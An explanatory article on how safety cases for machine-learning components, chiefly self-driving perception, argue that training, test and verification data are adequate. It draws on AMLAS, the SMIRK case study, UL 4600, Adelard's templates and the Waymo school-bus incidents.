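# Data Requirements and Dataset Coverage Arguments in Safety Cases for Machine Learning

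## What a safety case has to say about training and test data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined context. Regulators expect one in industries including nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Programmers traditionally wrote the software in these systems from specifications. A machine learning (ML) component instead learns its behaviour from examples, so its developers have to argue that the examples were good enough. Engineers still disagree about how much such an argument can establish.

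A stop-sign detector, the component of a self-driving car that finds stop signs in camera images, illustrates the difficulty. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious hazard, which is that the detector misses a sign and the car enters a junction at speed. The sign itself is specified in great detail. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023) sets a minimum size of 30 by 30 inches on single-lane conventional roads and 36 by 36 inches on multi-lane ones, and forbids any second message on the sign's face. An engineering drawing from the State of Maryland gives the dimensions of the sign's parts down to eighths of an inch.

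No document specifies how a stop sign looks in an image. The camera may catch the sign from an angle, at dusk, behind a branch or under snow. It may also catch a reflection in a shop window, which shouldn't count as a stop sign. A single high-definition frame consists of 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 numbers, and nobody can list the combinations that amount to a stop sign. So developers collect images, pay people to mark the signs in them, and train a model on the results. Paterson and colleagues, whose paper presents AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for ML components, describe this as replacing detailed specifications with representative datasets.

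### Learning from examples

Most such detectors come from supervised learning. Developers assemble a training set of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an input and each y is the answer they want for it. For the detector, x is an image and y records where the stop signs are. The method assumes that some function *f* links the two, so that y = f(x), although nobody can write *f* down. Training produces a second function, *h*, as an approximation to *f*. A loss function L measures how far h's answer for an image lies from the recorded answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the average loss small:

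(1/n) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Every term in that sum comes from an image in the training set, but the car will encounter other images. Developers want *h* to generalise, which means working on inputs absent from training as well. The formula does not guarantee this, because many functions can fit the same examples equally well and disagree about the next image.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification," because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. The rule "Brake for every stop sign that applies to this lane" determines what the car should do even at junctions that no engineer has visited, whereas a training set of a million images gives the answer only for those images.

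### Claims, evidence and context

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims and evidence. Context and assumptions also matter a good deal when the case involves data. Context specifies the circumstances in which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the authors rely on but deliberately leave unsupported.

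For a self-driving car, the most important piece of context is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its developers intend it to operate, such as places, weather, users and equipment. Whether a dataset is adequate can't be judged without a stated ODD, because the ODD determines what counts as a gap in the data. A dataset with no images of snow is badly deficient for a car that will work in Minneapolis, but the omission doesn't matter if the car will only ever drive in a city without snow.

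Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) of the SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". A small fragment about the detector's data could look like this:

```
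+------------------------------------+       +------------------------------+
| GOAL G1                            |       | CONTEXT C1                   |
| The test images show stop signs in |------>| List of operating conditions |
| every condition on list C1.        |       | in the car's ODD             |
+------------------------------------+       +------------------------------+
                  |
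                  v
+------------------------------------+
| SOLUTION Sn1                       |
| Count of test images per condition |
+------------------------------------+
```

The downward arrow means the count supports the goal, and the sideways arrow links the goal to its context. The standard prescribes a rectangle for goals and a circle for solutions. A full case would add at least one assumption here, for instance that the "rain" and "night" tags on the images are correct.

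Drawing the argument lets a reviewer challenge it, for example by asking whether list C1 includes signs partly hidden by a branch, or whether each condition needs one image or a thousand. Even if the count is accurate, the safety claim higher in the argument may be false. SCSC notes that GSN documents the argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true.

### What learning does to requirements and code coverage

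Conventional software has an established way of arguing that it has been tested adequately, and aviation's version is perhaps the clearest. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes how developers assess their tests under DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software. They first check that each written requirement has a test. Then they do structural coverage analysis, which looks for parts of the source code that those tests never reached.

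In a car, for example, the brake controller might be required to begin braking when a stop sign is reported within 60 metres. Engineers write and run tests for this requirement, and find that no test entered a branch of the code that skips braking while the car is towing a trailer. A requirement or a test may be missing, or a programmer may have left in a function that nobody asked for. An engineer can read the branch and decide which.

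With a learned component, engineers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. They can still state a broad requirement, such as "detect stop signs at up to 60 metres in the ODD", and write tests for it. But nobody can point to the weights that detect a sign behind a branch, or check whether other weights do something unwanted. Dmitriev and colleagues regard mapping weights to functions as practically impossible and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives.

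Code coverage remains achievable and stops meaning much. The program that runs a neural network is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, which the computer executes in full for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one randomly picked test input reached 100% code coverage. In the brake controller, a figure of 100% would show that the tests had entered every branch. In the detector it shows that somebody ran the program once. (Neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that a test set activates, is an attempt to put something more informative in its place.)

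Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, still apply when the specification is missing or engineers can't read the implementation. They weighted each method by the strength of its recommendation. Without a specification but with a readable implementation, the weighted share of methods that still applied was 50% for verification and 52% for testing. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, it was 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A neural network that detects signs has both problems. These scores are a rough guide to the loss of assurance because they don't measure how much danger each method removes, but they show that a missing specification rules out far more testing methods than an unreadable implementation does.

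Dmitriev and colleagues found a way around the lost traceability for one class of systems. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. They treat the trained model as low-level requirements, for which the standard sets no objectives at Level D, so the lost traceability no longer blocks approval. This seems a sensible route for aircraft functions with little at stake, but it doesn't help with components whose failure could kill someone.

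The obvious alternative for those is to write requirements for the data. A data requirement is a property a dataset must have, such as "at least 500 images of stop signs at night in rain". *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study aimed at the stricter Level C, treated its datasets as high-level software requirements. It tagged each data file with the written data requirements the file served, which in effect replaced the broken trace with one between documents and images. It then used the tags to review samples of the files and to see how the data were spread across the requirements.

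It is debatable whether the rebuilt trace counts as evidence. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) contains an earlier proposal to trace requirements to the training set, along with its reviewers' comments. One reviewer liked the discussion but objected that the proposal gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The reviewer's logic is right, because the trace shows which images were in the training set but not what the network learned from them. Still, "no confidence" is too strong. If the training set contains no night images, that is a good reason to distrust the detector at night, and a trace that rules this out removes that reason.

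### Training data and test data do different jobs

The reviewer's objection also raises the distinction between training and test data, which arguments about "the data" easily blur. Training data shape what the component does, while test data provide evidence about it. Developers need a separate set for each purpose because a model is almost guaranteed to score well on its training images. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so training cannot also serve as verification.

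*Sufficiency of training data*, a page of assurance guidance from the University of York, calls for training data that sufficiently represent the operating environment and scenarios, and for performance on test data that is not significantly below performance on training data. A large drop indicates overfitting, in which the model has fitted accidental details of its training examples. A small drop is only partly reassuring. If both sets come from the same cars on the same sunny streets, the two scores will be similar, but neither will measure how the model performs in fog.

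The effect of a gap in the data depends on whether it is in the training set or the test set. Suppose a detector finds 99.5% of stop signs in ordinary conditions and 60% on foggy nights, and foggy nights account for 2% of the signs the car meets. Its real detection rate is 0.98 × 99.5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 98.7%, so it misses about 13 signs in every thousand. A test set without foggy nights would give a rate of 99.5%, or 5 missed signs in every thousand. Adding foggy images to the test set corrects the estimate in the safety case but doesn't improve the detector. Adding them to the training set may well improve the detector, but developers can't confirm this without foggy test images. The worst case is when both sets lack foggy images, because the same gap then weakens the detector and hides the weakness. This can easily happen because developers often split one collection of images into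 the two sets.

Other defects mainly affect either training or testing. Copies of training images in the test set do not harm training, but they make the test results unreliable. A few wrong labels among thousands of correct ones may have little effect on training, but in a small test set each one can make a correct detection look like an error or hide a real error.

It can be hard to tell from outside a company whether data caused a failure. In 2025 robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, repeatedly passed school buses in Austin while the buses had their stop signs out. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets from the school district's police between August and early March. Waymo blamed a software issue in which the cars might slow or stop for a bus and then carry on, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A car that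 stops first has probably detected something, so the fault may lie in what the software did next. Waymo updated the software in November and announced a recall in December. That month it also recorded the district's buses, which it described as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*.

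On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus, and the cause had little to do with any dataset of bus images. The car had stopped, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) says the query concerns whether the 2025 recall worked.

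Engineers could train on recordings like those from Austin or hold them back to test the fix, but any recording that went into the fix is poor evidence that the fix works. A regulator who wanted to rely on the held-back recordings would need to know which ones they were, how closely they match the buses that the cars meet every morning, and whether anyone outside the company had checked. The same holds for the stop-sign detector and every other learned component in a safety case. What makes a dataset adequate, and who can show that it is?

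## The AMLAS data argument, from requirements to evidence

Engineers at the University of York designed AMLAS to answer that question one claim at a time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the safety work on an ML component into six stages. In the first, engineers identify which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component. In the second, they turn these into ML safety requirements, which are testable targets for the model's performance and robustness. The third stage covers data. Developers train the model in the fourth stage, independent testers verify it in the fifth, and engineers install it in the system and test it there in the sixth. Each stage ends with an argument in GSN, which the developers write by filling in a template called a pattern. They can also return to an earlier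 stage, for example to collect more images with bright sunlight if the model fails on them. The 2025 journal paper by Paterson and colleagues keeps the six stages and applies them to the stop-sign detector.

### From safety requirements to three datasets

The data stage starts from the ML safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames once the sign is within 80 metres, to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They combine these into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many of the signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real signs, and how closely its bounding boxes fit the signs. The detector must reach the target in varying rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are partly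 hidden or damaged.

Developers then derive the data requirements from those targets. For a system that makes diagnoses from X-rays in UK hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images that represent the types of X-ray machine used there, because machines elsewhere may process images differently. The developers also write a justification report explaining why data that meets the requirements would be good enough. The report may include both expert review and statistical analysis.

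The next step is to produce the three datasets. Developers build the model from the development data, which include what ML engineers usually call the training and validation sets, and compare candidate models on the internal test data. The verification data are used only once the developers consider a model fit for release. The people who make the datasets record in a data generation log how they collected, cleaned, labelled and supplemented the data, and why. If they filmed from an experimental version of the car, for example, they should explain in the log why the footage is still valid for the production model.

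Developers never see the verification data, because someone who knows about a test image can make the model pass it without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose one verification image shows a stop sign in fog with a branch across it. A developer who knows the detector misses that sign can add the image to the development data and retrain until the detector finds it. The test score goes up, but the detector may still miss other half-hidden signs in fog. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who collect verification data also need a different mindset from the developers. They look for realistic conditions that might make the model fail, including combinations that are rare in ordinary driving footage. For critical components, they may need to work in a different organisation from the developers.

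Finally, the team checks each dataset against the data requirements and records the validation results. A shortfall doesn't automatically disqualify a dataset, but the team has to justify it. For instance, collecting much footage of young children crossing in front of fast cars is impracticable. The team then uses the justification report, the log and the validation results to fill in the blanks in the data argument pattern.

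### The argument pattern

The top claim of the pattern, G3.1, covers all three datasets.

```
                 +-------------------------------+
                 | G3.1 The data used to develop |
                 | and verify the model are      |
                 | sufficient                    |
                 +-------------------------------+
                    |                         |
                    v                         v
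+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+
| G3.2 The data requirements   |  | G3.3 The data meet the       |
| are sufficient to make a     |  | data requirements            |
| suitable model possible      |  |                              |
+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+
                |                                 |
                v                                 v
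+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+
| EVIDENCE                     |  | One claim each for relevance,|
| Justification report         |  | completeness, accuracy and   |
|                              |  | balance (G3.4 to G3.7)       |
+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+

|

v
                                  +------------------------------+
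                                  | EVIDENCE                     |
                                  | Validation results           |
                                  +------------------------------+
```

(The diagram in the 2025 paper misprints G3.2 and G3.3 as G2.2 and G2.3.)

Relevance is how closely the data match the place, equipment and population that the system is meant for. Completeness means that the data cover all the operating conditions that matter. Accuracy means that the recorded values and labels are correct. Balance concerns how many examples each class or condition has, relative to what the task needs.

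G3.2 and G3.3 can fail separately. Suppose the only data requirement for the stop-sign detector were 10,000 correctly labelled images of stop signs in daylight. The developers could meet it, making G3.3 true, but G3.2 would be false because the detector would have learned nothing about stop signs at night. Requiring another 10,000 images taken at night would improve the requirement, but if the developers collected only 200 of them, G3.3 would be false. An engineer can settle G3.3 by checking the images against the requirements, but has no more complete list against which to check G3.2's claim that the requirements themselves are sufficient.

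### Five requirements for a road-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues fill in the G3.3 side of the pattern for a car that will drive in the UK. They write five data requirements, DR1 to DR5, and suggest evidence a developer might offer for each.

| Data requirement | Property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Relevance | The car will have a different camera, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
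| DR2: All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team must find and remove irrelevant signs |
| DR3: Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Accuracy | Labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4: Every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
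| DR5: Samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |

This safety case is an illustration, but real projects could easily have the same gaps. DR1 is hard to fail because it sets no limit on how different the images may be. Two cameras with the same resolution can still differ in their lenses, colours and behaviour in low light. Developers could get better evidence by filming the same signs with both cameras and comparing the detector's results.

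DR2 restricts only what may appear in the images, so the team can satisfy it by deleting German signs without adding British ones. A British give-way sign has the words "GIVE WAY" on it and its German equivalent is blank, so a strict check would leave the detector with no give-way signs to learn from. Paterson and colleagues list mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign among the detector's possible unsafe failures.

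The paper's evidence for DR3 describes training labellers to mark partly obscured vehicles, whereas DR3 concerns signs. This is probably a drafting error, but an assessor would have to ask whether the labellers were trained on signs, because judging where the hidden edge of a sign lies takes practice. The random check of finished boxes is better evidence, and it would be stronger if the paper reported the sample size and error rate.

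The team met DR4 by merging classes. The dataset may now have as many images of wildlife signs as of stop signs, but each individual wildlife sign is as rare as before, and the detector can no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning. That may be harmless if the car slows down in the same way for both, but someone has to make that argument about the car's behaviour, because a count of images can't support it. DR4 also sets no minimum, so ten images of every sign would satisfy it.

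DR5 concerns combinations of conditions, of which the paper's list allows up to 1,728, but the evidence covers only single conditions. A dataset can have many images with heavy rain and many with glare, but none with both. Hawkins and colleagues also require a justification that simulated conditions reflect reality well enough, and the example doesn't give one for its synthetic rain.

Paterson and colleagues write that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should over-represent difficult cases. That makes sense for a dataset meant to make the model fail, but it conflicts with the pattern, in which G3.3 covers all three datasets and all four properties. A verification set made up mostly of stop signs in fog would fail DR4 and DR5 by design. The simplest fix is to write separate requirements for verification data, with a minimum number of images for each condition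 that matters.

### SMIRK, a public safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike its training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system with its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. They limited the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed all 34 of AMLAS's artefacts and about 185 GB of images and annotations.

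Borg and colleagues wrote twenty data requirements, and a table links nearly all of them to the ML safety requirements they serve. Many are more specific than DR1 to DR5. For example, a box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits, and the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. The simulator made some of the evidence easy to get. The labels came from the positions where it drew each pedestrian, so they needed no human judgement, and automated checks confirmed the spread of distances and positions.

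Even so, the evidence doesn't always match the requirement. One requirement calls for pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The data generation log lists speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so none of the scenarios has a pedestrian standing still. Borg and colleagues cite the variety of box shapes, which indicates moving arms and legs, as evidence that they met the requirement. The omission matters because they note elsewhere that some detection systems have difficulty with stationary pedestrians.

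Another requirement is that the dataset include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The team took its list of types from the simulator's catalogue of eight figures: three women, three men in ordinary clothes, a male construction worker and a boy. A dataset that uses all eight is therefore complete by definition. That is reasonable for a car that will only drive in the simulator, but on a real road the list would leave out girls, female construction workers and anyone in a wheelchair.

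The team then split the data by figure. The development data contain two of the men and one of the women, and the boy and the construction worker appear only in the verification data. This makes the test demanding, because the networks were not trained on these two figures, but it also means that the development data alone don't satisfy the requirement for every type of pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the system still detected the boy in 99.4% of images. The pedestrian network alone missed the construction worker in 54 of about 69,000 images, but with the anomaly detector switched on, the system missed him in 2,600. The anomaly detector was trained on three people in everyday or business clothes, so it probably classified his appearance as an anomaly. The system as a whole still met its target of 93% within 80 metres, with 94.4%.

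Borg and colleagues had the most difficulty with negative examples, images of things that aren't pedestrians. Real footage is full of dustbins, trees and dogs, but in a simulator nothing appears unless somebody adds it. Their last balance requirement is that the data must contain both positive and negative examples. They included it mainly to match an earlier study and to avoid questions from assessors, and it is the only requirement missing from their table. They then found in experiments that adding images of cylinders was essential for the network to tell pedestrians from simple shapes, although only 0.23% of the final development images contained cylinders. They consider how best to specify negative examples in synthetic data an open question.

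Some of the other difficulties came from the people involved. Team members found it hard to accept that a detection can count as a false positive even when the box contains a pedestrian, if the box fits badly. Industry partners were reluctant to be named on anything that might suggest liability, so the published case omits most of the record of who contributed what.

### What G3.2 leaves to later stages

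Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its ML safety requirements. SMIRK's data requirements, for example, call for partial views of pedestrians, and the simulated scenarios supplied them. Yet the full system found only 78% of the pedestrians cut off by the edge of the frame in verification images.

G3.2 is therefore only a claim that developers can build a suitable model if the data meet the requirements. They might also build an unsuitable one, because training involves chance and many design choices. For example, detectors trained on the same images can perform quite differently in fog. Taken literally, the claim is very weak, because it would be true even if only one training run in a thousand succeeded. A more useful claim would be that competent developers using ordinary methods will probably succeed, but the pattern doesn't include that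 claim or a probability.

The later stages must provide the remaining support. In stage 4, the developers argue that they chose an appropriate type of model and training process, and that the selected model meets the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. In stage 5, the verifiers use the verification data to argue that the model meets those requirements. If the model passes, this strongly supports G3.2, since the developers have evidently built a suitable model.

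This only works if the verification data would have exposed an unsuitable model. G3.2 doesn't cover that, because it concerns whether developers can build a good model from the data, and verification data aren't used to build the model. Paterson and colleagues include a separate claim in the verification argument, G5.9, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context. Like G3.2, it is supported largely by a written justification.

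The two justifications can easily have the same gap. The conditions listed for DR5 include four levels of rain and four of fog, but no snow, although it does snow in the UK. The development data could therefore satisfy DR5 without a single snowy image. Verifiers who worked from the same list might not look for snow either, so the verification data would also lack it. Keeping the verification images secret from the developers would not prevent this, because both teams would have taken the operating conditions from the same document.

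### How far expert review can go

The main safeguard against such gaps is the expert review behind the justification report. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues used Fagan inspections, a formal way of reviewing documents. Each reviewer first read the document alone from an assigned perspective and noted problems. Two weeks after the individual reviews began, the group met to compare notes. The team then revised the document, and the reviewers confirmed that the changes dealt with the problems they had found. The parallel inspection of the system requirements found two omissions. Nothing required SMIRK to detect pedestrians regardless of their size or regardless of their appearance, and the team added both requirements. However, the reviewers all came from the organisations that wrote the paper, and outsiders might have noticed other problems.

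The team also used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate how many problems remained to be found. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds *a* problems, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. With 12 and 10 problems and 8 in common, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The reviewers have found 14 different problems, so about one remains. But the formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. A problem that neither reviewer would think of, such as the absence of snow, doesn't affect the estimate.

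A deeper limitation is that the reviewers read a list of requirements, while the model learns from the images. In *Practical guidance*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson describe the data as encoding the requirements developers want the model to embody. Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, agree and list nine areas in which a safety argument needs confidence in the training data. If they are right, the images can contain requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, most roadside signs in the German images will be on the right, whereas British drivers mostly see them on the left. None of the five data requirements mentions the side of the road, and a detector could learn to rely on signs being on the right.

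Experiments can find some of what reviewers miss. The SMIRK team treated the requirement for negative examples as close to a formality, then learned how much they mattered by training on cylinders. Developers could test how much other conditions matter by leaving one out of the development data, retraining, and measuring how much worse the model gets. That would give them a reason to ask for 500 images of heavy rain rather than 50, but they can only run the experiment for conditions they have thought of and can already test.

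*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, and uses safety analysis to identify hazards that dataset shortcomings could cause. This seems a better starting point than the four properties alone, because it ties each data requirement to a harm it should prevent. The analysis would probably have caught the missing give-way signs. DR4 might have been dropped, because it's hard to name an accident that equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code would prevent. Paterson and colleagues still list justifying the four properties from a safety perspective among their open questions.

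## UL 4600 and other ways to structure the argument

Safety analysis only catches hazards that somebody thinks of, so it helps to start from a list that other engineers have already compiled. UL 4600, the American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, contains a very long one. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) took up the idea in 2018, shortly after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, calls it a list of "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider", according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The list includes lightning striking a moving vehicle and detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

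UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is dated 17 March 2023 and added self-driving trucks. UL expected to revise the standard about once a year, but no fourth edition has followed. Engineers still use the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving*, an SAE paper from April 2026, combines it with ISO 5083 on the grounds that the older road-vehicle standards are insufficient for highly automated driving.

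### Prompts instead of a pattern

Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics the developer should consider. Mobility Engineering lists four grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Developers can set aside topics that don't apply to their vehicle, and UL expects them to add any that are missing from the lists.

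UL 4600 leaves the safety argument to the developer. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no required technology. The standard also doesn't prescribe what a safety case should look like, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. Two companies could therefore conform with quite different arguments about the same kind of dataset.

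Developers have less freedom to leave things out. In its summary of the standard's scope, UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. The developer must still deal with unforecast snow. In the example safety case, the developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough there for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

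In the UK road-sign example in AMLAS, the list of conditions left out snow, and nothing in the pattern drew attention to the omission. A developer following UL 4600 would have to explain it. The explanation might create a new data requirement. If the explanation is that the car stops when it snows, the car has to recognise snow, and its developers need snowy images to test whether it does.

### What the machine learning clauses require of data

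UL 4600 covers the effects of "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data", and UL explicitly names training and test data. The detailed requirements are in Section 8, on autonomy functions. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska worked through the first edition's clauses on perception and machine learning for a hypothetical driverless train. One of the train's components watches the doors and platform while passengers board. The table lists their reading of the clauses alongside what a developer might have to show for the stop-sign detector.

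| Topic | The train | The stop-sign detector (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Test images include adults, children, disabled people, animals and baggage trolleys | Test images include every condition in the ODD |
| Bias | The component must not systematically fail for people in wheelchairs | The detector must not systematically fail for faded signs |
| Independence | Training and test images are separate | No sign appears in both sets |
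| Rare events | Training data take account of improbable events with severe consequences | Training data include half-hidden signs at fast junctions |
| Gaps in the categories | The component copes with unlisted objects, such as furniture on the platform | The detector copes with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt |
| Right reasons | The component recognises a child by size and face, not by a doll | The detector responds to the sign, not to the white line on the road |
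| Changes | Any learning during operation can never affect safety | Engineers retrain offline and repeat the tests |

The test set also has to be under configuration control, so that an assessor can tell which version produced a result. For the last row, Haxthausen and colleagues think it would be very difficult to prove that learning in operation is safe, and they recommend retraining as a maintenance task instead. Their evaluation doesn't discuss how people collect or label the images, but a wrong label is incorrect data, so the standard's scope covers it.

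Some of these requirements need interpretation. Haxthausen and colleagues consider a test set unbiased if it has the same number of test cases for every kind of object on the platform. They also want the training data to produce the same probability of error for every kind. This second requirement would protect wheelchair users from a component that does well only on average, but it would also allow the same error rate for children as for baggage trolleys, which is hard to defend on safety grounds.

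Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that the evaluation is feasible for freight trains, metros and trams, though this was a thought experiment with no dataset. Their conclusion depends heavily on the design of the train. Each perception task has two channels, one using machine learning and one using conventional technology, and the train stops or slows down if they disagree for long. The paper treats the channels' failures as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities and argues that developers can then use smaller datasets. It considers it impossible at present to certify a train that relies on learned perception alone, partly because railway image collections are so small.

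The independence assumption needs its own evidence. If each channel misses 1 obstacle in 100 and the failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. But suppose all the misses involve people in dark clothing at night, who make up 2% of obstacles, and each channel independently misses half of them. Each channel still misses 1 obstacle in 100 overall, but both miss the same one 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, or once in 200. To rule this out, developers need test images of the cases that are hard for both channels, so the two-channel design doesn't remove the need for difficult data.

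### From prompts to an argument

The argument fragment below illustrates how a developer of the stop-sign detector might address coverage, independence and rare events. It doesn't come from UL 4600. The arrows run from the evidence up to the claim.

```
ILLUSTRATION

CLAIM      The test images can reveal whether the detector
           misses stop signs in rare but dangerous conditions.
               ^
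               |
ARGUMENT   The hazard analysis identifies these conditions.
           The test set has enough images of each one to
           expose a miss rate above the limit, and none of
           the signs appeared in the development data.
               ^
               |
EVIDENCE   E1  Hazard analysis, with a list of conditions
           E2  Number of test images for each condition
           E3  Locations of the signs in each dataset
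```

The prompts lead a developer to all three pieces of evidence but not to the argument linking them to the claim, which is the weakest part of this fragment. Suppose E2 contains 40 images of half-hidden signs at fast junctions, and the detector finds every sign. If the images are independent, a detector that misses 5% of such signs would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times). Whether 40 images are enough depends on the limit, which the evidence doesn't include.

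The independent assessor that UL 4600 requires might not catch this. The assessor may be an employee of the same company, and Safe Autonomy describes the assessor's work as primarily an audit of whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment is a self-assessment that draws on expertise within the development team. An auditor could confirm that E2 exists and is linked to the right claim without asking whether 40 images are enough to support that claim. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside assessor, which would help if the assessor also examined the reasoning.

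### Templates with built-in doubts

Adelard, a British safety consultancy, took another approach in templates it wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides the claim that data are adequate into three parts, which cover the general dataset that developers collect and curate for the application, the training process that turns the curated data into a model, and sources of doubt. Developers also have to define and justify how they split the data between training, validation and testing.

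The templates judge the general dataset on whether it is large enough, diverse enough, validated, and equipped with the right features for the task. They pair these with "defeaters", which are reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence:

- the validation data don't match the application
- nobody has dealt with biases in the datasets
- somebody has poisoned the datasets, meaning that they planted misleading examples
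- irrelevant features dominate what the algorithm learns.

Defeaters are useful because they make developers look for evidence against their own claim. A UK team could satisfy all four of AMLAS's data properties with German images in which most signs are on the right. The defeater about irrelevant features prompts a reviewer to ask whether the detector relies on the side of the road. The team could answer by mirroring some images of signs without text and checking whether the detector still finds the signs. Poisoning is also easy to miss under AMLAS, because a planted image can be relevant and correctly labelled and still teach the model something harmful.

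The positive claims are much vaguer. "Adequately diverse" could describe almost any large collection of road images. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) suggests that practitioners struggle with this vagueness. In its interviews with people who work on safety-critical ML, four interviewees complained that they lacked guidelines or processes for selecting training data, and one asked what "variety" of data was supposed to include. Another wanted safety standards to put more emphasis on data selection. Practitioners can record their criteria for diversity in a template that leaves "adequately" undefined, but it gives them little help in choosing those criteria.

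### More data where the risk is higher

Salay and Czarnecki's adaptation of ISO 26262 is more specific about what "adequate" means. They want developers to specify dataset requirements and then verify the data against them. The dataset must cover the input domain sufficiently and represent higher-risk inputs better, so that the model makes fewer errors on them.

Training reduces the average loss, so a condition that accounts for 1% of the images contributes only 1% of the terms in that average. If a developer raises the share of half-hidden signs at fast junctions from 1% to 10%, errors on those signs have a much larger effect on training. Giving dangerous conditions a larger share of the data contradicts the equal numbers in Haxthausen and colleagues' reading of UL 4600, but it seems the better rule for a safety case because it connects the amount of data to the harm that an error could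 cause.

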